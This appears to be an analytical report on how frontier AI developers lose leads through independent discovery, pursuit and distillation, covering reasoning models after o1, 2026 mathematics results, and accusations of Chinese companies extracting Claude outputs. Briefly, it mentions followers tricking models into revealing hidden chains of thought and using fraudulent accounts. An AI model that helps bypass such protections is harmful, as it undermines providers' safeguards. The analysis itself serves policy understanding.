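A developer that publishes nothing and loses no researchers can still lose an advantage, because a rival may work out the same technique for itself. In independent discovery, two teams reach the same result without either using knowledge of the other's work. Copying means taking the other team's method, whether from a paper, a recruit or a stolen file. Pursuit is between the two. A team hears that something can be done, or that a rival is close to doing it, and then works out its own method. Epoch AI likens this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run one, in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later.

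A dispute among mathematicians in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a discovery was independent. OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine reported that twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several closely related problems with the help of AI. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba, which Buckmaster had been building on for about a year, according to Scientific American. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) recounts that OpenAI began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and used roughly 10,000 AI agents.

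Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, according to the news site TNW. By OpenAI's account this was pursuit, but if Buckmaster is right it was closer to copying. Outsiders can't determine which account is correct because OpenAI holds most of the evidence of what its researchers had heard and what they told the agents.

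### Prerequisites or chance

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas argue that an invention becomes inevitable once its prerequisites are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives standard examples, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents almost simultaneously.

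The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961), arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that only those made once need explaining. Some of those may have been made only once because other scientists heard the news and dropped their own work. One of Merton's examples, retold in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is close to a test of perfect secrecy. The physicist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again without knowing of his work. The theory is itself a multiple discovery, since Merton (1963) observed that scientists, lawyers, engineers and historians had been pointing out multiple discoveries for a century and a half.

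The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce much the same pattern. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one at random. The expected number of apples that exactly $k$ men reach for is about

$$\frac{1000\,e^{-1}}{k!}$$

which gives 368 apples that nobody touches, 368 that one man finds, 184 that two men find and 61 that three find. Merton's collection of 264 multiple discoveries had 179 doubles and 51 triples. The match is less impressive than it looks, since Price could choose the number of apples to suit, and nobody can count the discoveries that no one has made.

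The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a company with a secret. If Merton was right, rivals will find the secret sooner or later. In Price's orchard, a man holding an apple has a 37 percent chance that nobody else reached for it. Merton's explanation seems to fit frontier AI better, because a few developers work on much the same problems, and new chips and published papers reach most of them at about the same time. But chance still affects which developer finds a technique first and by how much.

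### How long a discoverer stays alone

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that $n$ teams are looking for a technique and each finds it at a constant rate $r$ per year, so that a team working alone would need $1/r$ years on average. Together they make the first discovery after an average of $1/(nr)$ years. That leaves $n-1$ teams still looking, so the average wait from the first discovery to the second is

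$$\frac{1}{(n-1)r}$$

With five teams that would each need two years alone, $r$ is 0.5. The first discovery comes after about 4.8 months and the second about 6 months later. If the other four teams learn that the technique exists and this doubles their rate, that gap falls to 3 months.

The wait varies widely around these averages. Without the news, there is a 15 percent chance that the second discovery comes within a month of the first and a 14 percent chance that it takes more than a year. The leader's monopoly lasts 6 months on average, until the first rival finds the technique, but any particular rival takes two years on average, and the last of the four takes a little over four.

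In the model, all the teams are looking from the start, are equally good and work separately, and a team's chance of success in a given month doesn't depend on how long it has been trying. Real teams that have worked on something for a year are usually partway there, which shortens the wait. Followers with less compute can run fewer experiments, which lengthens it. If the other four teams worked at half the leader's rate, the average wait would be 12 months. Some teams may not start looking until they hear the news, which would far more than double their rate.

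### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI's o1 is the best-documented case in AI. The table shows what several developers released in the four months after o1 came out, and what they disclosed. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

| Date | Developer and model | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | Use of reinforcement learning on chains of thought; better scores with more training and longer thinking; raw chains hidden |
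| 16 November | Moonshot, k0-math | Mathematics scores, little about the method |
| 20 November | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | Visible chains of thought, no paper |
| 28 November | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | Weights, almost nothing about training |
| 19 December | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Visible reasoning, little about training |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Weights and a paper with the algorithm, the rewards and some failed attempts |
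| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | Detailed report on training, no weights |

All of these rivals released their models after OpenAI's announcement, and DeepSeek's paper credits o1 with showing that longer chains of thought improve results, so they were mostly following OpenAI. But DeepSeek and Moonshot had already done related work. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and used it to raise a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The Moonshot researcher Flood Sung wrote in January 2025 that one of the company's founders had seen how powerful long chains of thought were more than a year before o1. The founder had trained a very small model to do arithmetic with numbers dozens of digits long by writing out every step. Mainly because of the cost, Moonshot didn't follow this up until o1 changed its priorities.

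Sung's account suggests that the prerequisites were in place but that Moonshot lacked a reason to commit to the idea until OpenAI's product launch gave it one.

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, compared with each other, are a better example of independent discovery. After o1 came out, many outside researchers guessed that OpenAI was using tree search, in which a model explores many branching lines of reasoning, or a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well enough at scale. It settled on rewarding correct final answers, with a small reward for using the right format. An early version, R1-Zero, trained this way without any example solutions, went from 15.6 to 71 percent on a hard mathematics exam. Moonshot's report describes a similarly simple method, also without tree search or step-by-step grading. Because the two companies published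 on the same day, neither could have learned the method from the other's report, but they could still have shared gossip, and both could read the same earlier papers.

Dated records would be the best evidence of how much either company relied on OpenAI's work. Training logs from before OpenAI's announcement on 12 September 2024 would show what each had already tried. Many failed experiments after that date would suggest that a company was working out the method itself, since a team that had the full method could skip most of them. DeepSeek's published failures suggest this kind of search, though a company chooses which failures to publish. Quirks that two models share but that the task doesn't require would be evidence of copying. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which, if true, would make R1 partly a copy.

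Training compute is less informative. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, compared with a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1, but DeepSeek could have saved that compute through imitation, good engineering or both.

### Scaling laws

An older pair of discoveries also looks less independent on closer inspection. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition all fell along a predictable curve as they added training data. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported such curves for language models, with separate ones for model size, data and compute. If $D$ is the amount of text, their curve for the model's prediction error was roughly

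$$L(D) \propto D^{-0.095}$$

so ten times as much text cuts the error by about a fifth.

OpenAI's paper cites Baidu's 2017 paper as some of the work closest to its own. Dario Amodei, an author on the OpenAI paper, had also worked on speech recognition at Baidu, though he left before the 2017 paper. OpenAI therefore extended a known result. A clearer case of independent discovery involves Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, a group centred on MIT, who published a similar formula for the joint effect of model size and data in September 2019. According to the OpenAI paper, OpenAI had already finished its own work by then.

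Baidu had found the basic scaling regularity two years before OpenAI published on it, yet OpenAI built GPT-3. A rival that finds the same thing may not recognize its value, or may lack the money or nerve to act on it, and then the discovery narrows the gap less than it seems to.

### Two coincidences in late 2026

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

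$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

Since $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, this eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for any fixed $c$.

OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own soon after. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. It describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, OpenAI also dates its discovery to 16 October.

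The claim of independence is plausible, but it rests mainly on the companies' own dates. Anthropic's paper came out second, and researchers can follow up quickly once a proof is public. By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simplified proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, noted another simpler one a month later. Time-stamped logs of Anthropic's run would settle whether its result was independent.

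The other coincidence is harder to assess. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weakness or reached it in the same way. They had more reason than usual to be truthful about working separately, since they compete fiercely for credit, but that is weak evidence compared with a published proof.

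### Do similar models make similar discoveries?

If the timing of discoveries were random, two teams would very rarely find the same thing on the same day. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic each needed only a month on average to refute the hypothesis, the chance of the second refutation coming within a day of the first would be about 3 percent. Part of the explanation may be that both companies try many problems and people remember the coincidences. But both companies also train Transformers on much of the same public text, use reinforcement learning on mathematics, and give their models the same famous problems.

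In a smaller case, two teams used the same model to prove the same result. Scientific American reports that a researcher named Ragavan, working alone, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted their proofs on the same day. Both teams credited OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, then worked on it separately and used the model in different ways. The shared question and the model's release date explain much of the timing, and the shared model probably explains why both attempts succeeded.

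The same may happen across companies if a problem becomes solvable once models reach a certain level. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the refutation along with major results in harmonic analysis and quantum field theory, as one would expect if a new model had just made several hard problems tractable at once. In that case, the time between discoveries depends more on the gap between the models than on luck. A company whose models are six months behind would find the same result about six months later, even if nothing leaked.

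This probably applies less to AI training methods than to mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof with little compute, but a developer has to pay for training runs to learn whether a new method works. Similar models may also miss the same ideas, and a researcher who thinks of one that every developer's AI has missed could have it to themselves for a long time.

### Why secrecy rules can't stop it

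Secrecy can keep a rival from learning how the leader did something, but an independent discoverer doesn't need to be told. In the five-team example, even perfect secrecy leaves an average wait of only 6 months before another team has the technique. Hiding the fact that the technique works is worth at most the difference between 6 months and 3. If the leader hides it for four months and then launches a product that gives it away, the average wait is

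$$6(1-e^{-4/6}) + 3e^{-4/6} \approx 4.5 \text{ months}$$

so four months without sales buy about six weeks of extra lead.

Unlike a trade secret, a patent can generally be enforced against someone who later invents the same thing independently. But the owner must publish the method to get a patent, the patent applies only in the countries that grant it, and infringement inside a rival's private training run is hard to detect. Google's rivals kept building Transformers after it obtained a US patent on the architecture's attention mechanism in 2019.

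A government could order a company to keep a discovery secret, but that wouldn't stop another company's researchers or models from investigating the same problem. In the cryptography case, OpenAI's silence could not have kept the discovery from Anthropic, which had made its own. Although both companies withheld their methods, every capable developer and intelligence agency could learn from their announcement that such a discovery was possible.

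## Training on a rival's outputs: how it works and how much it gives

A follower can train on what the leader's model writes even if it never discovers the leader's method. In distillation, a developer puts questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar answers. Researchers developed the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of models, and companies regularly use it on their own models.

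### Learning from probabilities

A group of neural networks that average their predictions is usually more accurate than any one of them, but running them all takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained one small network, the student, to do nearly as well as the group, its teacher. They trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer, along with the correct answers. For a photo of a BMW, the correct answer is just "BMW", but the teacher's probabilities also show that the photo looks a little like a garbage truck and hardly at all like a carrot, so the student gets more information from each example.

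A network gives each possible answer $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues first divided the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher's scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and −2. At a temperature of 1, BMW gets 99.75 percent, and the other two probabilities are too small to affect training much. At a temperature of 5, the three get 71.8, 21.6 and 6.5 percent, and the student can learn from the differences between the wrong answers. Training then minimises

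$$L = -T^2\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; \lambda \log \hat{q}_c$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $\hat{q}_c$ is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1, and $\lambda$ is a small weight. The first term is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The factor $T^2$ keeps that term from fading as the temperature rises.

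Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. On a standard test, it made 146 errors when trained only on the correct answers and 74 when also trained to match a larger network's outputs. The larger network made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After one correction to how readily it answered "3", it still recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the larger network gave to images of other digits.

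### When only the text is visible

Customers of a commercial model normally see its text but not its probabilities, so a rival can't use this method. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, points this out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and notes that people now use "distillation" loosely for any training on a stronger model's outputs. The usual way to do that is supervised fine-tuning, with the loss

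$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's answer, and $q$ is the probability that the student gives that token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens.

A follower that trains only on a teacher model's text can learn the same thing as one that sees the teacher's token probabilities, but it needs far more answers. A model normally writes by drawing each token at random from its probabilities, so a token with a 70 percent chance is drawn about 70 percent of the time. Over enough answers, the average loss on the text approaches the loss on the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1. But each answer shows only one draw at each position, and a token with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear.

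As an invented example, suppose a follower asks a rival's model whether a customer can buy exactly 44 pens if pens come in packs of 6 and packs of 10. The model writes:

> Four packs of 10 leave 4 pens, which packs of 6 can't make up. Three leave 14, which doesn't work either. Two leave 24, which is four packs of 6. So yes, you can buy two packs of 10 and four packs of 6.

The follower stores the question and answer as one training example. During training, the student gets the text as far as "Two leave" and predicts what comes next. If it gives "24" a probability of 20 percent, the loss is $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6, and training adjusts the weights to make "24" more likely. At 40 percent, the loss would be 0.9. The same happens at every token, so the student learns to try an option, check it and move on to the next, as well as to answer "yes".

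### Four uses in training

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a rival's model in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). One is to ask it for synthetic data, such as thousands of new problems like the one about pens, with solutions. Another is to collect its chains of thought. Leading developers now hide these, and some followers try to trick the models into revealing them. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*).

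A less obvious use of a rival's model is data cleaning. The follower gives the model its existing text and asks it to find duplicates, errors and low-quality passages. This improves the follower's training data even if the data contains no text written by the rival's model.

Finally, the rival's model can grade answers during reinforcement learning. The follower's model attempts a task several times, and the rival's model supplies the rewards $r_i$ for a formula such as GRPO's. The pen problem doesn't need this, because a simple program can check the answer. CNAS gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language, which takes a capable model to judge.

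Because developers can use a rival's outputs in so many ways, it can be hard to say whether a model is distilled. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert imagines a developer that uses GPT outputs to train a small model to convert PDFs to text, then trains a large model from scratch on the converted text. Although GPT contributed to the large model, the large model was never trained directly on GPT's outputs.

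### How much DeepSeek's students learned

In the best-known public experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned base models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples from the development of its R1 model. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science), as reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

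| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

R1, like V3, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The largest student has 32 billion parameters in total and came within about ten points of R1 on every test. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, although Epoch AI describes the students as learning from R1's probabilities. The experiment is therefore a fair guide to what a rival could do if it can get complete chains of thought.

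The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored 16 points lower on GPQA, which depends more on knowing facts. That fits *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), which found that a small student gained more in reasoning than in recall even when its teacher was better at both.

The table's sixth row is the strongest evidence for distillation. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 47 percent on AIME. Distillation brought the same base model to 72.6 percent without reinforcement learning. But the examples used for distillation came from a model about 20 times as large, which first had to be trained with reinforcement learning.

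### A several-fold saving in compute

Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to express such gains as compute savings. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to match R1's students on GPQA, and hundreds or thousands of times as much to match them on MATH. Because the two results differed so much, Ho cautioned against relying on any single test and looked for cases where a model kept about 95 percent of its performance across many tests.

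One case was Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, and therefore with a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so Ho treats a sixfold reduction in compute as an upper limit. The other case was OpenAI's "mini" models, which do slightly worse than the full versions on many tests and clearly worse on some. OpenAI could distil these with full access to the teacher model, which a rival doesn't have.

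From this Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. A threefold saving would cut a leader's tenfold compute advantage to about 3.3-fold. This probably overstates the effect, because the follower still needs compute for experiments, its own reinforcement learning and serving its customers. Ho also doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

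### How many tokens it takes

Distilling R1 took about 4.3 billion tokens, based on DeepSeek's published figures of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. Ho gives a similar total of about 4 billion. CNAS cites 6.4 billion for the same data, a figure from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an early estimate that assumed 8,000 tokens per example before DeepSeek published the real numbers.

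The estimates for Claude differ because they cover different companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million unauthorised exchanges with its models. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Ho's figure of 100 billion covers MiniMax alone and corresponds to the low end of Lambert's range for tokens per exchange. The table applies Lambert's assumption to each company and compares the results with known fine-tuning datasets, some of them from RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*.

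| Text | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 500 million |
| DeepSeek-R1's examples (2025) | 4.3 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 130–325 billion |

A third of the Claude total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 12 to 31 times the size of R1's dataset. CNAS describes this difference as orders of magnitude, but "about one order of magnitude" would be closer. The companies' shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek's was smaller than the dataset it had made for R1. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

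MiniMax's share would have been enough to make a real difference to its fine-tuning. But token counts are a crude measure, because much of the text may never have gone into training. A company cleaning data with Claude may use many tokens to get a few worth training on.

### The strongest teacher isn't always the best

A follower also has to choose its teacher well. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired various teachers and students and found that models with 235 and 671 billion parameters often taught worse than one with 32 billion. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers were equally accurate, but one had been trained to keep its reasoning short. With that teacher, the student's score fell from 58.96 to 56.88, probably because the teacher skipped steps the student needed.

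The student's size matters too. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters got more useful guidance from correct solutions in its own style than from larger models, but on one test, a student with 1.7 billion parameters did better with an outside teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes checking the fit directly by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest.

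Despite these mismatches, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends the stronger teacher when the candidates differ substantially, partly because it provides more usable training data. The students in these experiments were also far smaller than frontier models, which should learn more easily from a strong teacher's reasoning. Still, Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers. A leader that withholds its best model may therefore hold followers back less than it expects.

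### Is distillation central to Chinese progress?

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies inferred from the scale of the extraction that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". A White House memo in April had said that distilled models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

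CNAS reasons that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it helped them. When Anthropic released a new model, for instance, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. It also notes that China has few companies like Scale AI that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get such data from American models instead.

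This is good evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs, but it costs little. Lambert points out that a company can pay for a rival's model as it goes, while a large cluster of chips is a huge commitment and export controls make the chips hard for Chinese companies to get. Companies may distill heavily because it is cheap and convenient, even if they could manage without it. American companies also distill their rivals' models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, Musk answered "Partly".

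Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, think that distillation mostly supplies starting data. A follower uses it to give its model some basic skill in a new area. Most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning, which has to use the model's own attempts because another model's answers don't show which mistakes the follower's model makes.

Starting data helps GRPO because it makes right answers more common early in training. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek drew 16 answers per question. At that group size, if a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries, only 1.6 percent of groups will contain a right answer. If distillation first raises its success rate to 5 percent, 56 percent of groups will contain one, which gives reinforcement learning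 35 times as many useful questions.

Millidge accepts that this is useful but thinks a follower could get started without it, for example by generating many answers and fine-tuning on the few that are right. In Millidge's experience, the harder problems are building varied tasks that a model can't cheat on and coping with unreliable checkers, and a rival's answers don't solve either of them.

The best evidence for this view is R1-Zero, which learned without any example solutions. In the latest version of DeepSeek's paper, R1-Zero scores 77.9 percent on AIME, 1.9 points below the finished R1. The later training stages mattered more for ordinary usefulness. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. R1-Zero also wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, about 35 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

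R1-Zero may have had some indirect help, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its pre-training text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out help from o1, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from August 2024, before o1 came out. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned in the usual way. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reasoning without a reasoning model to imitate. But the distilled 7-billion-parameter student in the table, which started from a newer base model, scored 55.5 percent.

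The two sides also interpret the shortage of Chinese data companies differently. Millidge argues that American developers do something similar to distillation when they pay human experts to write out their reasoning. China has plenty of experts, and Millidge suspects that its developers use American models because doing so is much cheaper and easier than paying experts. If so, losing access would raise costs and slow progress somewhat, but not stop it. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution likewise told a congressional committee that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, pointing to the original research that Chinese developers publish.

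For the strongest Chinese developers, Lambert and Millidge have the better case. DeepSeek showed that a large base model can learn to reason mostly from its own attempts, and a training outline from Interconnects shows that Z.ai's GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Distillation probably matters more to smaller developers, and to any developer entering an area where it has little data. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. He also sees distillation becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

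### Why outsiders can't settle the question

To measure directly how much distillation helps, analysts would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that they lack the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled text, which is scattered across many American services. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the results could soon be out of date, because using a rival's model to grade tasks of 10 million tokens may have very different effects from using it to grade tasks of 10,000.

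CNAS slightly overstates the first obstacle. DeepSeek has published base models, so outsiders could at least compare ways of fine-tuning them. Such smaller experiments could show how much a given amount of distilled text helps, but not how much of it a company used or what the company would have done without it.

Test scores don't show how much distillation has helped Chinese companies either. Their models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. That could be because programming and science skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies put their limited compute into skills that customers pay for.

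Some Chinese models generate text identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that they were trained on Claude's outputs. Other analysts compare the words and phrases that models tend to use, and Ho notes that one such comparison suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. These patterns may show whose text a model was trained on, although some could have come from ordinary web pages. They can't show how much that text improved the model.

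### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student model sometimes does better than its teacher, for example by learning from several teachers. In a speech recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks, each of which would get about 58.9 percent of short sound segments right on its own. Together they got 61.1 percent. A single student the same size as each teacher, trained on their combined probabilities, got 60.8 percent.

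Filtering the teacher's answers also helps. If a teacher solves a problem in only half its attempts, a developer that can check the answers will keep only the correct ones. While building R1, DeepSeek filtered the answers of an intermediate version that scored 74 percent on AIME. The next version, trained on the correct answers along with other data, scored 78.1 percent but did slightly worse on several other tests, including one of reading comprehension.

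A specialised student can outperform a more general teacher. In *Distill Globally, Adapt Locally* (2026), a small model learned from a large one to judge pairs of products for shopping recommendations. It found 86 percent of the true matches, against the teacher's 61 percent, but also produced more false matches. According to the paper, these results do not show that the student is better in general.

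A student can also start by imitating its teacher and then improve through its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek didn't do this with its Qwen students but expected it to help them considerably. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to good internal distillation from Opus.

It is easier for a student model to beat its teacher than to beat the newest model from the teacher's developer. If a follower needs three months to collect the teacher's answers and train on them, the frontier will have risen by about 3.5 ECI points by then, and the student must beat its teacher by more than that to take first place. The required margin is even larger if the leader was already using a stronger model in private.

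Kevin Xu of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, whom Lambert quotes, argues that Chinese companies that depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. On this view, cutting them off from distillation would help American companies for a while but might produce stronger competitors later. Xu is probably right about companies that do little besides distill. But Lambert considers the leading Chinese developers' reinforcement learning systems excellent, so those developers already seem to be learning much of what they need.

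## Attempts to stop unauthorised distillation

The leading American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese companies that distil these developers' models therefore do so without permission, usually through intermediaries. In 2026 American developers and officials made their first concerted attempt to stop them.

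### The accusations

In a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities and of disguising where its requests came from, TechInformed reported. Eleven days later Anthropic made its accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, attributing the 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

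The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy followed on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4. CNAS quotes the memorandum's finding that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with companies, help them develop best practices and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) mocked the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any. In June Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, a period that began the day before the memorandum.

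On 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The table shows these counts beside the February figures.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
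| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total, but not all of them became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. They saved some of these exchanges for training, but part of the total is covert resale.

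Even so, the new figures weaken the case that Claude mattered little to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude over two weeks in July would total 121 to 303 billion tokens if they were as long as Lambert assumes, or 28 to 70 times the dataset it made from R1. DeepSeek introduced V4 in April, too early to use any of this data, but the data could matter a good deal to its next model, depending on how much DeepSeek kept.

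The relaying also exposed Chinese secrets to an American company, so Beijing may want it stopped too. One person, whom Anthropic thinks probably worked with the Chinese military, believed they were using Kimi when they uploaded surveillance records of someone being tracked in Chengdu.

### Testing the security agencies' advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI, which called distillation the core of Chinese AI strategy, set out their case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3.

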